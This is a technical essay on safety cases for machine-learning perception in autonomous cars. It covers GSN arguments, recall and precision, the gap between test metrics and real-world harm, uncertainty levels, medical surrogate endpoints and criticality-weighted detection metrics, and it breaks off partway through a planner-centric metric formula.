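# Safety cases for machine-learning components with unvalidated mitigations and metrics

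## Safety cases and learned perception

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In many industries, developers write a safety case and assessors or regulators review it before the system goes into service. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires one. The broader term "assurance case" also covers other critical properties, such as security.

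A safety case is harder to make when part of the system is a machine-learning (ML) component, whose behaviour is learned from data instead of set by rules a programmer wrote. Developers can measure many properties of the component and add safeguards meant to make its errors rarer or less harmful. But they often cannot show that the measurements track real-world harm, or that the safeguards reduce it by any known amount.

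In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) require a safety case for an autonomous system to cover at least what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it is trustworthy enough for a first deployment, and whether it will stay that way as environments and threats change and parts fail.

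### A pedestrian detector and a four-box argument

A car might have a camera behind its windscreen and a neural network, the pedestrian detector, that marks the people in each image. Ordinary software then works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and, if so, applies the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned part of a similar pedestrian emergency brake.

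The car's developers also set an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. An ODD can restrict weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent, according to *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from the automotive consortium MISRA. Suppose this car's ODD is town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, without snow.

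A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test report or an analysis. The argument is the connected series of claims that leads from the evidence to the overall claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but does not support.

Engineers often draw all this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a publication of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. A minimal diagram for the detector, with invented figures, has four boxes:

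- a rectangle at the top (a "goal" in GSN) with the main claim: "The detector finds pedestrians well enough for the car to brake in time";
- a second rectangle below it with a narrower claim: "The detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres";
- a circle at the bottom (a "solution") that points to the evidence: "Results on 20,000 labelled test images";
- an oval with the letter A beside the top rectangle, for the assumption: "The test images resemble the streets on which the car will drive".

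Lines with solid arrowheads, meaning "supported by", run from the top rectangle to the second and from the second to the circle. A line with a hollow arrowhead joins the top rectangle to the oval and shows that the claim is made only where the assumption is true. Larger diagrams add parallelograms, called strategies, that explain the reasoning between one level of claims and the next.

The upper solid line represents the strong claim that finding 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres is sufficient for timely braking. SCSC states that GSN documents an argument without establishing its truth, but it lets readers see which parts to challenge. A critic here would challenge the oval, and also the upper line, since nobody has said why 95% is enough. MISRA warns that in larger arguments every lower claim can hold and the top claim still fail, because a problem emerges from the combination or because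 one organisation has assumed something false about another's work. For example, the detector's supplier may count on a clean lens while the carmaker counts on a detector that copes with a dirty one.

### Training and testing the detector

To build the detector, developers collect images and have people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. The network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it produces its own boxes, each with a confidence score. An algorithm measures how far these are from the human labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network's boxes mostly agree with the labels, even though no one has written down what a pedestrian looks like.

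The developers then run the network on labelled images that they held back from training. They choose a threshold, say a score of 70%, above which a box counts as a detection, and sort the results. A true positive is a pedestrian whom the detector marked, and a false negative is one it missed. A false positive is a mark where no pedestrian stands. A true negative is an empty patch of image that the detector correctly left alone; every image contains endless such patches, so developers of detectors seldom count them. From the other three counts come the two most common metrics:

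$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector marks 950 of them along with 150 signposts and shadows. Recall is 950/1,000, or 95%. Precision is 950/1,100, or about 86%. A lower threshold would generally catch more of the 50 missed pedestrians but also produce more false detections. A false negative can mean the car doesn't brake for a person, while a false positive can cause a needless emergency stop with a lorry behind it.

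The scores behind these counts can be unstable. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. With a threshold of 70%, the network would report a pedestrian in the first frame but not in the second.

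### How engineers come to trust ordinary software

Engineers who assess conventional braking software start from hazards, such as unintended braking. They work backwards from each hazard to the failures that could cause it (fault tree analysis), or examine what would happen throughout the design if a signal were late, missing or too large (a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP). From this they derive safety requirements for the software and break them down by module. They record which requirement each piece of code meets and which test checks each requirement. Colleagues review the code, and tools check it for errors such as division by zero without running it. Testers measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have executed. A branch that no test reaches suggests that a test is missing or that the code has no purpose.

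A function's integrity level determines how much of this work it needs. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, notes that the standards calculate this level differently. The cross-industry standard IEC 61508 bases it on how much risk the function has to remove, the avionics standard DO-178B gives more weight to severity, and ISO 26262 also takes into account whether the driver could still control the vehicle.

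Some of these methods remain useful for the software around a neural network. Training data pass through a long chain of software libraries, often in Python, and mistakes there can degrade the finished model, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend static analysis of that code where the tools exist. The methods are much less useful for the network's weights. Processing a single image runs nearly every line of the network's code, so full structural coverage reveals almost nothing about which pedestrians the network misses. A reviewer who opened the weights file would find millions of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

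### Hazards without a fault

Most conventional safety work addresses faults, such as a broken sensor, a coding error or a wrong unit, but the detector can contribute to a death without any fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard. It uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a limitation of specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The specification is insufficient if nobody decided whether a person on a kick scooter counts as a pedestrian. Even if the developers defined what counts as a pedestrian and trained the network accordingly, its performance may still be insufficient, for example because it scores a woman with an umbrella below the threshold when the sun is low behind her.

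The low sun in that example is a triggering condition, an operating circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* says a triggering condition initiates a system reaction that may end in a hazardous event. Triggering conditions can be mundane. ISO mentions that the optical properties of the windscreen may matter for a camera. It also says that poor perception and sensitivity to varying inputs are especially relevant in machine learning.

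Developers cannot eliminate such cases just by specifying them, because no specification they write captures everything people want from the car. Burton and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap, and attribute it to three causes: the environment is complex and keeps changing, the system is complex, and the machine now makes decisions that a human driver used to make. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a person asked to drive from York to London, who fills in the missing details on the way. An engineer has to specify those details beforehand or hope that the training data covers them.

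Machine learning can produce a pedestrian detector without a definition of a pedestrian. Burton and colleagues argue that this shifts the difficulty from specifying the behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches an intent that nobody wrote out in full. Developers can make this easier by restricting the operational design domain (ODD), though this makes the car less useful. Pappas, a speaker in the US National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, observed that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a required performance, while ML researchers want a model that generalises across all environments.

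### Five principles and a learned detector

Hawkins and colleagues summarised what the main software safety standards and good practice have in common as "4+1" principles. Four concern requirements and behaviour, and the extra one concerns how much confidence each of the four needs. They wrote the principles with ordinary software in mind, and all five are harder to apply to a learned detector.

Principle 1 asks developers to define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards. The requirements should be concrete enough to name the failure, as with the infusion pump whose software registered one keystroke as several and turned 10 mL per hour into 100. The detector's failure is easy to name, since it misses a pedestrian, but harder to specify. The requirement must state at what distance the detector has to find a person, how much of the body can be hidden,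 and for how many frames it may lose her. The semantic gap first becomes a problem here, though developers may be able to close much of it. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) traced the hazards of a lane-centring function down to requirements on the network that detects the lanes, and concluded that effective, traceable requirements are achievable. They describe their case study as the first detailed one of its kind, but it covers a highway, where road authorities paint the lanes to a standard that has no equivalent for pedestrians.

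Principle 2 requires developers to preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the danger with an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in 1993. The requirement that spoilers and thrust reversers deploy only on the ground was sound. In simplified form, the software took "on the ground" to mean more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked, on one gear, and its wheel slid on the water without reaching that speed. The software met its detailed requirements, but the aircraft overran the runway and two people died.

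Weight on the wheels was a measurable stand-in for being on the ground, and it failed in conditions its designers had not considered. Recall is a similar stand-in for "the car will not hit people". The detector has a further problem because its requirements are not broken down past "find 95% of pedestrians" to individual layers or weights. The labelled images serve as the detailed specification instead. If they include hardly any wheelchair users, the specification is incomplete, and there is no written requirement in which a reviewer could notice the omission.

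The third principle is that the software must satisfy its safety requirements. Even for ordinary software, the evidence for this is never complete. Hawkins and colleagues cite the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where testers had not sufficiently tested the flight software against brief false touchdown signals. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Engineers can supplement tests of conventional code by reasoning about its logic, but they have much less to reason about with the detector, and a correct answer on one frame is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

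Mathematical proof is of limited help. Researchers can sometimes prove pointwise robustness, meaning that small changes to one image will not alter the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues reject this as evidence that the whole system is robust, and suspect that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. One obstacle is that a proof needs a formal statement of what to prove, and there is no formal definition of "every pedestrian".

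Principle 4 requires developers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, the software resumed using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, because a restart had erased the record of the failure. Investigators could trace the upset to a design decision, and in principle an analyst could have found it beforehand by asking what a restart does. In the detector, the equivalent of a design decision is spread across the training data and weights, so developers mostly discover hazardous behaviour when it occurs. They can then add training images or fit a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs, but making these changes does not show that the new version misses fewer people on the road or that the monitor catches the inputs that matter. Hawkins and colleagues already found that conventional standards discuss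 this kind of analysis least.

The remaining principle, 4+1, is that confidence should match the software's contribution to system risk. No other system can take over if the Boeing 777's flight computer fails, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, and the two fail independently enough that less confidence in the software is needed. Both approaches are difficult for the detector. Proofs are mostly infeasible. A radar could reduce reliance on the camera, but Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming that diverse components fail independently, and want developers to consider how correlated the failures are, using experimental data where possible. The evidence is also hard to judge. Hawkins and colleagues ask how far each type of evidence can support a principle,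 which is uncertain for a recall figure.

None of this rules out a safety case for the car. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the causes of uncertainty that keep arguments about AI-based systems from reaching the level of integrity expected of conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to conventional methods that together "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. That guarded conclusion seems about right.

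The developers of the pedestrian detector can truthfully report a recall of 95% on their test images and a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs. They want to claim that the car is acceptably safe on the streets of its ODD. To support that claim, they need to show that recall tracks the collision rate and that the monitor prevents a known share of collisions. Nobody has shown either yet, so the metric and the mitigation are unvalidated. What may a safety case claim based on them?

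## What it means for a metric or a mitigation to be validated

Validating a metric means showing that it tracks the safety property it stands for in the setting where the system will operate. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean showing that the car hits fewer people in its ODD when recall is higher, and roughly how many fewer. Validating a mitigation means showing that it reduces the relevant failures in that setting by a known amount. The monitor for unfamiliar images would be validated if the developers had driven comparable streets with and without it and found that it prevented, say, 20% to 30% of dangerous misses.

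Serious failures are rare, so this takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails to brake for fewer than one pedestrian in a million, the developers would need about three million independent encounters without a failure. So they measure something more frequent and hope that it predicts the rare event.

Medical researchers do the same when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. The FDA, the US drug regulator, calls such a substitute a surrogate endpoint and sorts surrogates into candidate, reasonably likely and validated. On that scale, recall is at best a reasonably likely surrogate for collisions. A car can't brake for someone it never detects, so there is good reason to expect a connection, but nobody has established how strong it is.

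### What does not count as validation

Developers can measure recall very accurately on a given set of images by having three people label each one, settling the disagreements and checking the counting code. The medical term for this is analytical validation, which *A unified classification approach rating clinical utility of protein biomarkers* defines as validation of a test's technical performance, not its usefulness.

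Statistical confidence describes how likely a measured value is to be close to the true one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates how many images engineers need to test a network that detects no-entry signs at airports. With 26,393 independent images, the measured miss rate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more than 1.2 percentage points from the true rate. This result holds only if the images are representative of operation, and it applies to missed signs, not accidents.

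Compliance with a process is different again. Pai explains that aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on rigorous development instead. Engineers who follow them have probably found and corrected most of their mistakes. But the component fails to detect the woman with the umbrella and the low sun behind her even though no one made a mistake that a review would catch.

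Popularity is the weakest evidence that a metric or mitigation works. Before 1989, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. Nobody had verified that the drugs prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of them, flecainide and encainide, increased sudden deaths, as the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts. The extra beats were an unvalidated metric, and the drugs were an unvalidated mitigation. A safety case relies on the same kind of evidence when it cites a metric because hundreds of papers report it.

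### The safety contract

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use a short series of formulas to locate what is missing. They start with a safety contract:

$$\forall i\in I.\;\;A(i)\Rightarrow G(i,M(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs, $i$ is one input, such as a camera image, and $M(i)$ is the model's output for it. $A(i)$ means the input meets the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system: the street is lit, there is no snow, and the lens is clean. $G(i,M(i))$ means the output meets the guarantee. In words, whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantee.

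In snow the assumptions are false, so the detector fulfils the contract whatever it does. Developers can therefore make the contract easier to fulfil by adding assumptions, but they then need a separate argument that the car operates only where the assumptions hold. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that a quantitative argument can overestimate safety if it ignores use outside the intended scope.

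The guarantee for a pedestrian detector has to cover distance, occlusion and consecutive missed frames, as the requirements under Principle 1 did. It can also restrict how failures are distributed. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) mentions requiring errors to be spread equally across classes of input and confidence scores to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

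No realistic detector meets its guarantee for every input. The developers therefore need only show that it does so with high enough probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in I,\,A(i)\wedge G(i,M(i))}\Pr_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i\in I,\,A(i)}\Pr_{ODD}(i)}\;\ge\;AC$$

$\Pr_{ODD}(i)$ is the probability that the car encounters input $i$ in operation. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the numerator adds up only those for which the output also satisfies the guarantee. The fraction is the probability that the detector's output satisfies the guarantee when the input satisfies the assumptions. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest value that the developers and their assessors will accept, perhaps 0.9999. Because each input is weighted by its probability, a weakness in a common situation lowers the fraction more than the same weakness in a rare one.

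Nobody can calculate this fraction for a car in traffic. The distribution $\Pr_{ODD}$ is unknown, and developers usually can't tell from a model's output whether the car would have avoided a hazardous action. They take a finite sample $S$ of inputs, choose a property $P$ that they can check, and count:

$$\frac{\#\{j\in S: A(j)\wedge P(j,M(j))\}}{\#\{j\in S: A(j)\}}\;\approx\;\frac{\sum_{i\in I,\,A(i)\wedge G(i,M(i))}\Pr_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i\in I,\,A(i)}\Pr_{ODD}(i)}$$

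The symbol $\#$ means "the number of". If each $j$ is a labelled pedestrian and $P$ means that the detector marked that pedestrian, the left side is recall. Both sides are success rates, although *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes them as failure rates. Subtracting each from 1 gives the failure rates. The sign between the two sides stands for an assumption, and a developer who wants to validate recall has to replace that assumption with evidence.

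### Two leaps and the gap they leave

Moving from the right side of the last formula to the left takes two separate leaps. The developers replace the guarantee $G$ with the property $P$, and they replace the whole ODD with the sample. Let $r$ be the share of the sample with property $P$, $p$ the true probability of $P$ in operation, and $g$ the true probability of $G$ in operation. Then

$$r-g=(r-p)+(p-g)$$

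This difference is the assurance gap, and nobody knows its size. A perfectly representative test set would make $r-p$ almost zero but leave $p-g$ unchanged. Choosing a property that matched the guarantee perfectly would remove $p-g$, but the sample could still be unrepresentative. If the two errors have opposite signs, they may cancel, and the test result would then agree with experience on the road by luck.

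Pai's airport example gives an idea of how large $p-g$ can be. The braking system allows the network to examine 12 images of each no-entry sign, and confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. The safety assessment tolerates a failure to confirm in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. If the images are independent and the network misses the sign in each with probability $q$, the probability of seven or more misses is

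$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{12-k}$$

This stays within the limit as long as $q$ is below about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% (a recall of at least 90%). At a 10% miss rate, the system would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000.

But successive video frames are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, a network with the same 90% recall fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is about 2,000 times as often as in the independent case and 500 times the limit. Pai keeps the independence assumption for setting the requirement, but wants engineers to verify the component on correlated images against every requirement, including the one on failures per taxi operation. Checking failures per taxi operation is indispensable because a system with 90% recall per image can be either good or useless.

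### A wet night in town

Invented figures for the pedestrian detector illustrate the other error, $r-p$. Suppose the developers test an improved version on images with 20,000 pedestrians. Only 1% of these, or 200 people, are out in rain at night, and the detector finds 70% of them. It finds 99.3% of everyone else. Its overall recall is

$$0.01\times0.70+0.99\times0.993\approx0.990$$

The car then goes into service in a town where 10% of the pedestrians it meets are out in rain at night. The detector is the same, but its recall is now

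$$0.10\times0.70+0.90\times0.993\approx0.964$$

Misses have risen from about 99 to 363 per 10,000 pedestrians, nearly 3.7 times as many. The 95% confidence interval around the test result, about 98.9% to 99.1%, did not reflect this increase. Testing on more images in the same proportions would only have narrowed the interval around a detection rate that was wrong for this town.

If the developers know how often it rains at night, they can reweight the results. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for keeping a separate estimate for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and divided the validation images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of the 24,650 people overall and 65.0% in clear daylight. On rainy nights it found 58% of 375 people, and in fog at dawn or dusk only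 5 of 22. The pooled figure had almost no statistical uncertainty, but it did not show the weaker performance on rainy nights or the lack of data in fog.

When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations according to their frequency, the average recall was still 65.3%, though their measure of its uncertainty was 21 times as large. The average could hardly have changed, because the frequencies came from the same images. Estimating recall for a wetter town would require that town's frequencies. Herd and colleagues also point out that the method can't account for conditions that nobody defined. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, leaving many with hardly any data.

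*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the operating distribution itself, for components such as the camera system of an underwater vehicle. It approximates the distribution from a dataset, possibly the training set, and combines it with estimates of how robust the network is around each image. This gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input, which the paper uses in the vehicle's safety case. But if the dataset has too few images of murky water, the estimated distribution will probably underrepresent them too.

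Test images are also difficult to choose. Burton wants them to be representative of the input space and capable of exposing failures, but these aims conflict. A test set with half its pedestrians in night rain would expose the detector's weakness quickly, but the recall measured on it, about 85%, would not be representative of any real town. Developers probably need both kinds of test set and have to keep their results separate.

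### Four levels of uncertainty

More data can resolve some of these doubts but not others. Burton and Herd distinguish the two kinds with a hierarchy borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The table applies this hierarchy to the detector's 99.0% recall.

| Level | What is uncertain | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomness | Variation inherent in the world, measured by variance | Whether it finds the next pedestrian depends partly on chance glare, posture and sensor noise |
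| 2. Statistical confidence | How closely the data pin down the estimate | 20,000 pedestrians give a 95% interval of 98.9% to 99.1% |
| 3. Completeness of evidence | Whether the relevant evidence is there at all | Only 200 pedestrians are in night rain, there may be no wheelchair users, and nobody has tested whether recall tracks collisions |
| 4. Knowledge of structure | Whether anyone understands what produces the outcomes | Nobody has a full account of what makes the detector miss people, or of everything that should count as a pedestrian |

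They combine the levels with a severity scale that runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Uncertainty is mild if people know enough to make a precise judgement, such as a sound probability, and severe if they can make only a partial or imprecise one. By their definition, an argument deserves high confidence when the uncertainty about its assertions is no more than mild at each of the four levels.

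The detector's recall rates well at levels 1 and 2. More test images of the same kind would further improve level 2 but not levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd analyse a pedestrian-recognition network and find that people can define a pedestrian only qualitatively, which may leave severe uncertainty or even ignorance at level 4. They suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that less depends on the definition. They place the doubts about a monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, at levels 3 and 4. Such inputs are rare and hard to define, so developers struggle to test whether the monitor catches them.

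The hierarchy sorts doubts but contains no rule for deciding when severe uncertainty has become mild, so two competent assessors could disagree about that. It does help explain why a more cautious number is no substitute for validation. Herd and Burton trained a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 98% of 480 construction signs. They used a calculus called Subjective Logic to allow for the small sample and for errors in the network's confidence scores, and advised assuming no more than 94%. The lower figure is more prudent, but they want further empirical work on how well such results capture the actual statistical uncertainty. It also measures only how often signs are recognised, not how often a car would fail to hand control back to its driver before a construction site.

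### Hard cases

If the developers had shown that recall tracks the collision rate in a dry southern city, the metric would be valid for that city. In a rainy northern city, the same recall could correspond to a different collision rate, because the misses might involve different people, at different distances, on roads where the car needs longer to stop. A safety case for the northern city can reuse the southern evidence only if it explains why each of these differences doesn't matter.

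Evidence of harm has the same limits. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of two groups, 390 patients in all, whose irregular heart rhythms began in the upper part of the heart. Survival over six years did not differ significantly between the groups, and the review concludes that the deaths in CAST, whose patients had a different kind of arrhythmia, can't be extrapolated to people like these. The comparison at least studied the relevant patients, but one that small could easily miss a moderate effect, so it doesn't show whether flecainide is safe for them. For a car, the setting can also change while the written ODD stays the same, for example when electric scooters arrive. Pai recommends considering how long the input distribution will stay stable, since a failure probability is constant only over that period.

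A mitigation may also work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose the developers add a few thousand computer-generated night scenes to the training data, and careful trials on the streets where the car will drive show that dangerous misses fall by a third. This mitigation is validated under the definition above, which requires a known reduction in the intended setting but not an explanation. But the developers have no basis for predicting what happens if they change the camera or retrain the network, so they would have to repeat the trials. The safety case should list the changes that require new trials.

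Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much weight to give an explanation of how a treatment works. The antiarrhythmic drugs had a plausible mechanism and still killed people, which Howick takes as a reason to rank statistical evidence about outcomes above evidence about mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman thinks the case can't support that conclusion, because the drug industry's financial interests distorted the research. There is little need to take sides for the detector, because road trials are needed to establish the size of the benefit, and an explanation mainly helps in deciding how far that benefit extends.

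A metric causes the most trouble when it becomes a target. Suppose managers reward the team for higher recall on the same 20,000 test pedestrians, of whom only 1% are out in rain at night. The team tunes the network until its recall on everyone else rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, while its recall in night rain falls from 70% to 60%. Measured recall rises from 99.0% to 99.4%, but recall in the rainy town falls from 96.4% to 95.8%. The team hasn't cheated, and it may not notice that the car has become more dangerous there.

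The heart drugs failed in a similar way. Extra beats predicted sudden death until doctors began suppressing them with drugs that themselves caused sudden death. Medical regulators therefore look for more than a correlation. International guidance summarised in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists a plausible biological link, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* is stricter, requiring for regulatory validation that the surrogate fully capture the treatment's effect on the outcome.

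A similar trial for recall would compare versions of the detector that differ in the ways developers change them in practice, such as more training images, a lower threshold or a larger network. It would test whether the versions with higher recall cause fewer dangerous failures. Without that comparison, a rise in recall is weak evidence that a new version is safer, though a very low recall would still be a good reason to keep the car off the road.

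## Perception metrics and the harm they stand in for

Before anyone can count a detection as correct, someone has to decide how closely the detector's box must match the labelled one. Developers usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's label is a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as a correct detection if the developers require an IoU of at least 0.5, but as both a miss and a false detection if they require 0.7. The car would probably brake the same way in either case.

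Average precision (AP) combines the results at all confidence thresholds into one number. The developers plot precision $p$ against recall $r$ as the threshold varies, and take the area under the curve:

$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard score in detection research. It is the mean, over object classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, of average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve covers a range of confidence thresholds, but a car in service runs at only one, so most of that area describes settings it will never use.

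The driving dataset nuScenes has its own variant, which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out. A detection counts if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and AP is the average over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) then adds five error terms:

$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{\text{mTP}}\big(1-\min(1,\text{mTP})\big)\Big]$$

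Each mTP is an average error in the position, size, orientation, speed or attributes of the objects that the detector did find.

Neither mAP nor NDS has a term for how near a missed object was, how fast the car was closing on it, how long the error lasted, or whether the error changed how the car drove. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Gauerhof (2024) argues in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

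### Fifty missed frames

Suppose developers test two pedestrian detectors on the same 1,000 video frames, recorded at 10 frames a second, with one pedestrian in every frame. Both detectors miss the pedestrian in 50 frames, so both have a recall of 95%. Detector A misses one frame in every 20, while Detector B misses the same woman for 50 frames in a row, or five seconds.

A car at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, travels 1.4 metres during one of A's misses. Tracking software, which joins detections from successive frames into paths, can bridge a gap that short. During B's lapse the car travels 70 metres. If the woman is standing 40 metres ahead when the lapse begins, the car reaches her in under three seconds, before B detects her again.

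Long lapses also occur with real detectors. Kaul and colleagues show a recording in which BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera images with laser scans (LiDAR), has no matching detection of a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. But a detector can find a vehicle and still be recorded as missing it. Their matching limit is 2 metres, so a box 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, even though a real car might cope with that error.

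Developers could tell A from B by reporting the longest run of misses for each pedestrian. They would need labelled video, because a test set of unrelated images contains no runs.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that a miss at 10 metres counts five times as much as one at 50. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested a version of AP with this weighting in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. Distance alone is crude, because a pedestrian 10 metres behind the car gets the same weight as one 10 metres in front.

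Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary pedestrian at distance $R$, a car at speed $v$ and a reaction time $t_r$, their equations reduce to

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-v\,t_r)}$$

With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 14 m/s must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop before a pedestrian 40 metres away, at 6.2 m/s² if the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and at 10 m/s² if the distance is 14 metres. They take 10 m/s² as the limit of emergency braking. The Maximum Deceleration Rate of a miss is the highest deceleration needed at any point during it. They rate a miss as critical from 4 m/s² and as imminent above 6 m/s². For phantom objects they use False Speed Reduction, which is the average braking that the phantom would cause multiplied by how long it lasts.

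Only the phantom score depends on duration. If one of detector A's isolated misses occurs when the woman is 14 metres away, it gets the same 10 m/s² as detector B's five-second lapse. The metric captures distance and closing speed but not how long the miss lasts, which is the difference that matters most in this example.

Across three detection systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the chosen criticality thresholds. There was also a trade-off between phantom detections and missed objects. For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion's phantom detections added up to 4,723 m/s of needless slowing, compared with 60,242 m/s for AB3DMOT, an older system, but its missed cars added up to a higher braking demand, 9,766 m/s² compared with 7,550 m/s². Kaul and colleagues ran every system at the same confidence threshold, which suits some detectors better than others, so a different setting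 might change the ranking.

The most severe ratings can be misleading because the method scores any object that could conceivably reach the car's path, without using a map of the lanes. About 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that it rated critical or worse were off that path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, not for certification, and they did not compare the scores with collisions.

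Other proposals weight perception errors similarly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises undetected objects in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for detection time, but warns that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle. *EPSM* (2025) covers lane detection as well as object detection, and demonstrates its metric using statistical sensor models with controllable errors.

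### Scoring the planner's response

The planner is the software that decides where the car goes and when it brakes. A perception error that leaves the planner's decision unchanged probably did no harm in that moment. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced a score based on this idea, called planning KL-divergence (PKL).

They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square over about the next four seconds. They run it once with the labelled objects $o^*$ and once with the detector's output $o$, and add up the differences over the future time steps $\Delta$:

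$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

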